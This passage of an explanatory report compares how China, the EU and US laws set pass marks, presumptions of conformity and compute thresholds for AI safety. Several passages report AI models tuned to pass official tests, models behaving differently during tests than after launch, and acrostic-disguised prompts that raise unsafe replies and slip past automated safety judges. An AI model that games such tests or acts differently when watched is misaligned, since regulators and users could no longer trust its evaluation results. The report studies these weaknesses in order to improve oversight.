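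There is no public evidence that Chinese companies redraw the sample until they pass. A more legitimate way to improve their score is to change the model, and the standard suggests that providers tune it using a bank of risky questions and then test it again. This is sensible engineering, provided the final test uses questions that were not in the model's training data. Otherwise the test has the same contamination problem as SWE-bench. The standard requires monthly updates to the question bank but does not expressly require separate questions for tuning and testing.

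An industry has grown up around this preparation. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a Wall Street Journal report on agencies that, like test-prep services, help companies train their chatbots for the exam. Many human pupils learn something from test prep, but whether the models do depends on how closely the agencies' practice questions resemble the real ones.

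A standard could deal with repeated attempts by requiring new questions each time, a record of every attempt and a higher pass mark to offset the extra chances. To allow five attempts and keep the overall chance of wrongly passing a model with a true pass rate of 90% at about 5%, a regulator would have to set the pass mark for each 1,000-question test at about 92%.

### Failing a whole category and passing overall

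The standard sets no pass mark for individual risks. If the questions were spread evenly over the 31 risks, a model could fail every question on three risks, about 9.7% of the total, and still pass.

Even with a minimum number of questions per risk, a model can sometimes fail every question on more than three risks and still pass. In a bank of 2,000 questions, nine of the less heavily tested risks could have 20 questions each. A model that failed all 180 of these and answered the rest correctly would score 91% on the whole bank. It could infringe copyright, reveal trade secrets and defame people on every question testing those risks and still usually pass.

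The minimums are fixed numbers of questions, not shares of the bank, so a larger bank can make this worse. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a Wall Street Journal report from July 2024 that the regulator required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions. If a bank of 20,000 had only the minimum 20 questions on each of the 14 less heavily tested risks, a model could fail every question on these risks and still score 98.6%. A sample of 1,000 would also have about a 36% chance of missing a given one of these risks entirely. However, the standard requires the bank to be "representative", so an official could object to such a lopsided one.

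The refusal test closes part of the gap. It covers the 17 risks in the first two groups but need not cover the other 14. If its questions are spread evenly across the 17, a model that refuses none of the questions on one of these risks will usually miss the 95% mark.

Separate pass marks for each risk would be a more direct solution, but they would require many questions. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, 29 acceptable replies out of 29 on one risk are enough for 95% confidence that at least 90% of replies on that risk are acceptable. Testing all 31 risks this way would take 899 questions, fewer than the present test uses. But the model would have to answer all 899 acceptably, and a model that is 99% acceptable on every risk would do so in only about one in 8,400 tests. A workable version would have to allow some failures on each risk, and would therefore need far more questions.

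Real models have weak categories. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) used multiple-choice questions on 31 risk categories, a different kind of test from the standard's. DeepSeek-R1 answered 71% of the questions correctly overall but only 50% of those on discrimination. R1's overall score would have missed a 90% pass mark, but a better model with the same kind of weakness might pass.

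### The wording of the questions and the graders

The number of bad replies a tester finds also depends on how directly the questions make the request. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 538 risky questions and statements in plain Chinese, then disguised them in various ways, such as acrostics, to get 8,877 more. They tested four Chinese models on all of them, and the models gave unsafe replies to between 0.9% and 3.4% of the plain versions and between 11.7% and 30.1% of the disguised ones. If only the replies labelled unsafe count as failures, all four models would clear a 90% mark on the plain set and miss it on the disguised set. The researchers judged the replies by an internal company policy rather than the standard's 31 risks, so the models may well comply with the standard. But Appendix B doesn't require disguised questions, and the provider writes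 the question bank.

*ELBench* (2026), a test of models for education, found a similar contrast. Chinese models refused 94.7 to 99.7% of the requests they were supposed to refuse, while American models refused 39.5 to 50.4%. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, several Chinese models scored 40 to 70%, while GPT-5.4 scored 100%. This is what one would expect if Chinese developers had trained their models to refuse questions that look like those in the official test. The results don't show that the official test is the cause, however, because some of the refusal questions cover topics that are sensitive in particular regions.

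Grading also introduces errors. Yang and colleagues also tested seven automated safety judges, and all of them missed more unsafe replies when the request was written as an acrostic. If a classification model misses three in ten unsafe replies and never flags a safe one, a model whose true rate of unsafe replies is 14% will score 9.8% and pass. The manual check guards against this, which is a good reason to keep both methods, but in an in-house assessment the people reading the replies work for the company that wants the pass.

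### The regulator's own test

After the provider scores its own model, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs its own tests before it accepts a filing. According to Bit Wise, companies set up test accounts for the CAC's provincial offices, and some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies. Officials can send a model back for several rounds of further tuning. Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, citing an article in Wired, reports that the local office then forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval.

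This second test could catch much of what the first one misses. The officials do not have to use the company's questions, and they probably see the product with its filters on because they test it through an account. Outsiders don't know which questions the officials ask or what score they require, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the officials care most about the content of the replies. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that a CAC team had audited the company in a conference room at its office. The company failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, asked its peers for advice, adjusted the model and passed the second time, in a process that took months (Language Log quotes the passage).

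Scholars disagree about what to call this system. Bit Wise cites Angela Huyue Zhang, who describes a registration requirement that spares companies from needing a licence, and Matt Sheehan, who thinks regulators run it more like a licensing regime because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. The accounts of the testing fit Sheehan's description better, because in practice companies need an official's approval to launch.

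Nobody can calculate a failure rate, because the government publishes only successful filings. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* counts 302 services by the end of 2024, plus 105 applications that were built on already filed models and registered with local offices. A later, undated page by the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions gives 796 and 481, and reports no publicly disclosed denials. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, since a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may keep trying for a long time, and others may give up. The list of filed services does not show how many attempts each one needed.

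Little is known about how models behave after filing, and the accounts conflict. Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, a retelling of the Financial Times article, reports a developer's remark that models must answer questions during the test but that nobody checks them once they are live. Some companies then block whole subjects, such as anything about President Xi Jinping. If that is common, the 5% limit on refusals holds for the models on the day of the test but not for the services people use. Bit Wise, however, reports signs that the CAC stays in contact with companies after launch, and the standard requires providers to have a procedure for reassessing a model after important updates. Running the standard's own test on a large number of filed services after their launch would settle much of this, but no published study has done so.

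### Setting the acceptable failure rate first

Levy and Perl (2026) propose a more formal pass mark in *Bounding the Black Box*. They argue that regulators in the EU, the United States and China demand safe AI without defining acceptable risk in numbers. Under their two-stage proposal, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs for which it has to hold, ε. The authority makes these value judgements publicly, before anyone tests the system. A statistical test then calculates an upper limit on the system's true failure rate, and the system gets a certificate only if this limit is no higher than δ.

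The point about numbers is not quite right for China. GB/T 45654-2025, which had been in force for five months when the paper appeared in April 2026, allows at most 10% of outputs to contain a listed risk. Unlike the proposal, though, the Chinese test doesn't fix the range of inputs, because each provider writes its own questions, and it makes no allowance for chance when comparing the observed score with the pass mark. Under the proposal, uncertainty counts against the developer, who can reduce it by testing more.

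For the second stage, Levy and Perl use an existing method called RoMA, which needs no access to the inside of the system. For a network that recognises objects in pictures, it works as follows:

1. The tester takes a picture that the network labels correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, all within the range ε.
2. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label.
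3. A statistical test checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, the tester tries to transform them so that they do.
4. From the curve, the tester calculates the chance that a wrong label's confidence will cross the level that counts as a failure.

The curve can be used to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample. An extension called gRoMA repeats the procedure for many randomly chosen pictures of one category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of any independent values within known bounds.

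Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so δ is 10⁻⁹. They then divide this budget among three disturbances: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. Each has a weight, ω, for how often it occurs, and its own failure limit, and the weighted limits may not add up to more than δ:

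Σ ωᵢ × δᵢ ≤ δ

If the lens is scratched in 1% of operating hours, for instance, a quarter of the budget would allow a failure probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ in those hours. The regulator would then have a list of separate targets, rather than only the single average that the Chinese standard provides.

Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept. They tested no braking system and report no measurements, although their conclusion says that the procedure "produces a concrete, auditable certificate" for one. They also mention that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they do not give the result. For a margin t and a permitted chance of error α, the formula is

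n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

With t at 10⁻⁹ and α at 1%, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. A computer that processed a billion pictures a second would need more than 70 years. The method as described therefore cannot certify the brake in the paper's example. It is practical for a limit like China's. A sample of 1,000 gives a margin of about 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a model would pass with no more than 61 bad replies. Under the exact calculation for a simple count of good and bad replies, it could pass with up to 84, which supports the paper's description of Hoeffding's limits as "notoriously conservative".

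The estimate also assumes that the values follow a bell curve. In an earlier study that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA came within 1% of the exact failure probabilities for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons. That is close enough for a limit of 10%, but if 1% means one percentage point, the error could be up to ten million times the braking limit. With language models, small spelling changes often produced values that did not fit the curve even after transformation. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures in one comparison, but the method gives no formal guarantee when the values don't fit the curve. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the values fit and marking the rest as uncertified. This is honest as long as the buyer sees what has been left out, but a developer could narrow the range until it covers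 little of the system's real use.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate, like other results from random samples, does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside ε, and that a material change to the system requires a new test. They encourage developers to retrain and test again after a failure but do not discuss how repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. At 95% confidence, a system just over the limit could have up to a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

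The strongest part of the proposal is the first stage, which a regulator could adopt with a simpler statistical test. Levy and Perl want the failure rate and the reasons for it published so that the people affected can contest them. China's standard includes the rate but not the reasons. The organisations that drafted it include Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose models have to pass, and the text includes no explanation of why they and the other drafters chose 90%.

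## Presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it sets no pass mark like China's 90%. European standards bodies work out what providers should do to meet the requirement. A provider that follows their standards gains a presumption of conformity, which authorities can rebut. As of December 2026, only one standard appears to have this effect, and it covers how a provider manages its work, not how well its AI performs.

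### From a legal requirement to a presumption

The tenants' chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, because it only gives information. If its maker also sells software that ranks job applicants, that software will have to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III.

Article 15 requires the software to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Cybersecurity includes resisting attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. The instructions for use must state the software's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The Act sets no numerical thresholds, so a provider whose software misjudges one applicant in twenty cannot tell from the text whether that is good enough.

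The process that is meant to answer such questions has five steps, most of which the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes:

1. The Commission sends a request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, stating which legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act it named ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
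2. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
3. CEN and CENELEC approve and publish the standard. Companies can now buy and follow it, but it has no special effect under the Act.
4. The Commission reviews the standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the standard maps its clauses to the articles they cover.
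5. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to the standard now benefits from the presumption, but only for the requirements that the standard covers.

According to the FAQ, the presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". The maker of the recruitment software would otherwise have to explain why its error rate is appropriate. Under the presumption, it shows that it followed the relevant clauses, and the authority has to explain why that was not enough. The standards remain voluntary, and a provider can prove compliance in another way, but it then has to justify its approach itself. It can also follow only part of a standard. The European Commission's revised request of June 2025 describes a presumption that extends to the requirements covered by "those standards or parts thereof".

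If the standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, which confer the same presumption. The FAQ calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", which is right as a contrast with codes of practice but leaves out common specifications.

### The shortcuts in Article 42

Article 42 adds three ways to satisfy particular requirements without a harmonised standard. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42* gives the current wording.

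One presumption concerns data. If a provider has trained and tested a system on data that reflect the place, people and circumstances of its intended use, authorities presume that it meets Article 10(4). This nearly restates the requirement, since Article 10(4) already requires data suited to that setting. Recruitment software trained and tested on German applications and sold in Germany could benefit, even if those applications reflect decades of biased hiring. The presumption does not cover the parts of Article 10 that deal with bias.

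Cybersecurity certificates issued under the EU's Cybersecurity Act also create a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, "in so far as" they cover those requirements. A certificate for secure data storage would therefore not create a presumption that a model resists doctored inputs.

The third shortcut, new in 2026, applies to products under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Under Article 42, a product that meets the conditions in that law "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. "Deemed" is stronger than "presumed" because it normally rules out proof that the product fails those requirements. To challenge the product's compliance, an authority would probably have to show that it did not meet the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act.

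### How an authority can rebut the presumption

Suppose that a national market surveillance authority, which checks products after they go on sale, hears that the recruitment software ranks older applicants too low. The Act entitles the authority to see the provider's documentation and its training and test data. If these and its own tests are not enough, it can demand the source code. It can then take action in several ways:

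- It can show that the provider did not follow the standard, in which case the presumption never arose.
- It can show that the standard does not cover the requirement in dispute.
- It can show that the software breaches the requirement even though the provider followed the standard.
- Its government can object formally to the standard itself, under the EU's general law on standardisation. The Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference in the Official Journal.
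- Under Article 82, it can order the provider to act even if the software complies with the Act, provided that it still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another protected public interest.

The lack of pass marks makes it harder to prove a breach by a provider that followed the standard. In China, a system that gives 850 acceptable replies in 1,000 fails the test. An EU authority that measures 85% accuracy in a recruitment system still has to argue that this level is not appropriate, and the provider will have documented its reasons for thinking that it is, as the standard recommends. Nobody knows how strong the authority's evidence will have to be, because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

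The presumption also applies only under the AI Act. A rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law, where the provider's compliance with a standard may be one piece of evidence among others.

### Which systems never meet an outside assessor

Article 43 sets out who assesses a high-risk system before it goes on sale. Under internal control, the provider assesses the system alone. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, and checks that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product.

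Under the other route, a notified body examines the management system and the documentation. It can ask for more tests or run its own, and if nothing else is sufficient, it can get access to the trained model. Its certificate lasts at most four years for the uses in Annex III. Under either route, a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
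|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, where these are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for the police, immigration or asylum services |
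| AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery | Whoever assesses the product under that law |

The first row covers seven of the eight areas in Annex III. Software that ranks job applicants, scores loan applications, marks exams or assesses asylum claims can therefore reach the market without any outside assessment, whether or not a harmonised standard exists. A provider may hire a commercial assessor, but the Act does not require it. Providers can also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk because it does not pose a significant risk. They must then record their reasons, which authorities can request, and enter the system in an EU database.

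Providers of biometric systems must use a notified body until the harmonised standards are complete, after which they can assess the systems themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, explains that a product containing high-risk AI does not automatically need assessment by a notified body. If the law for that product lets a manufacturer who follows harmonised standards assess it alone, the manufacturer can keep doing so, but must also follow standards that cover the AI Act's requirements. The manufacturer must still meet those requirements. The product remains high-risk even if its manufacturer opts for internal control, according to the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, as reported in Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

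Self-assessment is normal in EU product law, and authorities can still inspect a system after sale. This works well for many products, such as toasters, because users soon notice faults. But a rejected applicant usually does not know how the software ranked her or whether it would have treated someone else differently, so fewer complaints will reach the authority.

### One standard in December 2026

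The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 their boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures". The package included a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available in the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

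The first standard was EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and its reference was published in the Official Journal on 14 October. European Parliament Research, updated a week later, describes the remaining standards as still under development. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), which surveys the law as of 2 December, reports no second standard.

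EN 18286 gives providers a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The standard explains how to define, implement and maintain such a system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it is not specific to any sector. To follow it, the maker of the recruitment software needs procedures for testing, handling data and dealing with faults, but does not have to meet a minimum accuracy for ranking applicants. Following EN 18286 does not by itself give a company a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

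Good management improves products, but the standard's coverage is easy to overstate. On 23 July 2026, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described the British edition as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The standard gave no presumption then, because the Commission did not cite it until October, and its presumption now covers only one article. A housing official who read the announcement could easily conclude that a supplier that met the standard had a compliant product.

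The standards for accuracy and robustness may not contain pass marks either. A general standard has to cover systems for grading exams as well as systems for border control, and no single accuracy figure would suit both. The standard could more easily specify how a provider should choose its measures, justify its targets and report its results. This would make testing more consistent, but the provider would still decide what counts as a pass.

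### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because standards were late and national assessment systems were slow to be set up.

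The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If citing the other standards takes as long, CEN and CENELEC have to finish them by early September 2027 for the Commission to cite them before the Annex III rules apply. That would leave providers almost no time to put the standards into practice, so most of them would need to be finished several months earlier to give providers comfortable time.

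The Omnibus also reduced the number of systems the rules cover by narrowing the definition of a "safety component", which no longer includes, for example, AI intended only for convenience or efficiency. It allows the Commission to limit duties under the AI Act where another product law already gives equal protection. It also extends the simplified form of quality management, previously open only to the smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized ones.

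The Omnibus also addresses the supply of notified bodies. Many already exist under older laws on medical devices, machinery and other products, but to assess AI systems permanently, they need a designation under the AI Act. National authorities have been able to grant this designation since August 2025. It is unclear how many bodies have received one, and the Omnibus describes the national systems as delayed. The Omnibus temporarily lets notified bodies under the older product laws assess AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. A body designated under several laws will also need to apply only once.

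The bridge ends on about 27 January 2028, six months before the rules for AI in products begin to apply. It can help manufacturers who want an early assessment, but any body still without its new designation in February 2028 would lose its powers just as demand was rising. The bridge does not cover biometric systems that are not part of such products. Their providers need either a body designated under the AI Act itself or a full set of harmonised standards, which would let them do without one. The Commission will be responsible for any third-party assessment that the Act requires before the sale of systems supervised by its AI Office, such as a chatbot made by the company that built the underlying model.

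### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which other companies can build into many kinds of product. All providers of these models have documentation and copyright duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that depends mainly on the computing power used in training, must also evaluate the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

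Article 40 would also grant a presumption of conformity to providers of general-purpose AI models if they had a harmonised standard to follow. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one, according to European Parliament Research. Until a harmonised standard is available, Articles 53 and 55 allow these providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The Commission has endorsed the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

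Following the Code helps a provider because the Commission regards its measures as a suitable way to meet the duties. The provider can answer the Commission's questions with documents in an agreed form instead of having to show that its own methods are adequate. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But no provision creates a presumption of conformity for providers that follow the Code, so the Commission can examine whether a provider assessed and reduced its model's risks without first having to rebut one. Following the Code is therefore evidence of compliance, like the chatbot's certificate under the weakest of the four legal effects.

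In practice the difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models and would find it awkward to tell a company that following a Code the Commission had endorsed broke the law. The difference matters more if a company signs the Code but follows it badly, or if new evidence shows that one of the Code's measures does not work.

### What common benchmarks leave out

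The Code lists capabilities and tendencies that providers of the most powerful models should consider when they assess systemic risk. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how far well-known benchmarks cover that list. They drew up a list of 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking and evading human oversight, and nine tendencies, such as hallucination (presenting false information as fact) and discriminatory bias.

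The researchers chose the benchmarks by reviewing public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They left out coding and mathematics tests, which they considered less relevant to safety, and added one newer test that did not appear in the companies' reports. The final six benchmarks had 194,955 questions in total, including 115,700 from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and 58,492 from BBQ, a test of social bias.

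A language model then sorted the questions into the Code's categories. To check its classifications, Prandi and colleagues compared them with human experts' labels for a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark.

On average, 61.6% of the benchmarks' relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned a lack of reliable performance. If each question counts only once, that leaves 7.2% for the other 20 categories. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A company could therefore publish excellent results on all six benchmarks and have no evidence about these risks.

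The result depends a good deal on the choice of tests. The six benchmarks leave out SecureBio, a specialised safety test that the review found both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. They also leave out coding tests, although coding skill is relevant to offensive hacking and automated AI research, which are both on the Code's list. Other specialised tests of dangerous capabilities exist too, such as UK AISI's hacking tests. The zeros therefore show a gap in six popular question sets, but not necessarily in AI evaluation as a whole.

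The sorting is also hard to explain. BBQ's questions, which test for social bias, make up 30% of the total, yet bias is not one of the two large categories. Either the language model assigned many of these questions to another category, or the averages give BBQ little weight. A different language model or averaging method might produce quite different percentages. The count also treats every question as equally important, although a regulator would learn more from one realistic test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer than from thousands of quiz questions on the subject.

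Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks are "insufficient, on their own" for compliance, and that conclusion holds despite the objections. If the Commission requests a standard for general-purpose models, its drafters will not be able to build it from the benchmarks that companies already report. They would need tests like those METR and UK AISI run, which involve problems of elicitation and cheating.

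### Certainty for providers and decisions by private bodies

The case for harmonised standards begins with the vagueness of the law. Without a common text, a company might meet a different view of what "appropriate" accuracy means in each of the EU's 27 member states. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work out its own position, but a firm of twelve people probably can't. Delays to the standards therefore hurt small firms most. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations developing AI applications, calls the standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

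The price of the documents is a lesser obstacle. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells its edition of EN 18286 from 149.80 euros. Ten standards at that price would cost about 1,500 euros, much less than the staff time needed to apply them. The charge is harder to justify for a rejected job applicant who wants to read the rules the hiring software's maker claims to have followed.

The case against the presumption concerns who decides which risks are acceptable. Article 9 requires that the risks remaining after a provider's safety measures be "judged to be acceptable". For a bicycle helmet, engineers can make most of that judgement by measuring impacts. For recruitment software, someone has to decide how much more often it may wrongly reject women than men, or whether a small gain in accuracy justifies a larger gap between them. These are questions of equality law and politics. A technical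 committee that answers them exercises public power without being elected. If it instead tells each provider to set and document its own limits, the presumption may protect a judgement that the provider made in its own favour. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate in advance, which would avoid both outcomes but require a different figure for each use.

Outsiders also have trouble finding out who takes part in setting the standards. CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* describes a civil society organisation's complaint that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish participants' names or the minutes of their meetings. The organisation also argued that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests. The Commission replied that participants share the minutes and membership list among themselves, and cited data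 protection and copyright as reasons for not sharing them more widely. By contrast, China's standard for generative AI names the organisations that drafted it.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission whether it had the expertise to review the finished standards, what criteria it would apply, and whether it would replace deficient standards with common specifications. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

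Consumer and public interests have some representation on the committee. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. The Commission also reviews the standard before citing it, but how useful this check is depends on the answers to the Ombudsman's questions. If officials mainly confirm that the annex mentions the right articles, the committee's choices will take legal effect almost unchanged.

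On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would address several of these complaints. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), it would make the process more transparent, help small firms take part and make certain standards free to read. It would also cut the average development time for a standard from about six years to four. Even then, a standard started when the AI Act's high-risk rules first apply, in December 2027, would not be finished until December 2031.

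## Legal thresholds based on compute, revenue and developers' own risk findings

Test standards take years to write, so some laws instead use numbers that are easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model (its "compute") or the developer's annual revenue. A company above the threshold has to test its models, publish a safety plan or report incidents. Unlike a pass mark such as China's 90%, which models have to reach in a test, these thresholds are used to determine whose models must be tested. A model below the threshold may therefore never have been tested.

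### What "below the threshold" means

Suppose the maker of the tenants' chatbot tells the housing office that the underlying model "is not a systemic-risk model under the EU AI Act". The claim may be true because training the model took too little compute, but the official will probably take it as reassurance about safety. Falling below the threshold doesn't show that a model is safe, just as having too little turnover to trigger a tax audit doesn't show that a company is honest.

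Journalists can make a similar mistake. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, sorts developers by compute, revenue and spending, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that it would set obligations "according to what a system can do". Legislators use compute because more of it usually produces a more capable model, so readers easily confuse compute with capability.

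Mistakes at a threshold are also harder to discover than mistakes at a pass mark. When a bad model narrowly passes a test, someone can check the score and report later, but there may be no report on a dangerous model that falls below a threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a compute threshold with a test that works like a pass mark, although the test has no numerical cutoff. The threshold determines which models the bill covers. For the biggest developers, an outside assessor then judges whether they have achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

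### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

Under the *EU AI Act* (2024), a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Comparing every model with the most advanced ones would take a lot of testing, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication).

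Engineers estimate this number with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

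This presumption works against the provider, unlike the presumption of conformity for those who follow a harmonised standard. Article 52 sets out how a provider can rebut it:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean that it presents no systemic risk.
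3. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. If it rejects them, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

Evaluation results are obvious evidence for the second step, since a provider could submit scores that place its model well behind the leading ones. This argument becomes easier to make over time, because the definition refers to the most advanced models while the compute threshold stays at 10²⁵ operations until the Commission changes it. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could have been among the world's best in 2023 and far behind them in 2026.

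But the provider benefits here from low scores, which poor elicitation can produce. If the Commission accepts the results, the provider is also exempt from the Act's duty to evaluate the model for systemic risk, so one set of weak tests could remove the requirement for all the later ones.

Being above or below the 10²⁵ threshold does not settle a model's status. The Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A supplier's truthful statement that its model used less than 10²⁵ operations therefore does not rule out systemic-risk status.

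### The American limits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risks.

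New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, has the same two limits. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used the cost of training compute instead of revenue, but later amendments brought it into line with California. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's HB 286 also combined 10²⁶ operations with $500 million in annual revenue, but died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it.

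The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Two founders of an AI assurance company write in The Korea Times that the law will require the largest developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. The same threshold can therefore have quite different consequences in different states.

The federal bills use other measures. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, with financial thresholds based on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. The rival AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The bill's two tests are based on the cost of training and what an operator earned from the system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

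| Law or bill | Size of training | Money | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations (rebuttable) | None | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, large developers | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| FRONTIER Act, base tier | Over 10²⁶ operations | None | Transparency and incident reports |
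| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Also a safety framework and an annual audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Also assessment by a licensed outside body |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | Keep the ability to shut the system down |

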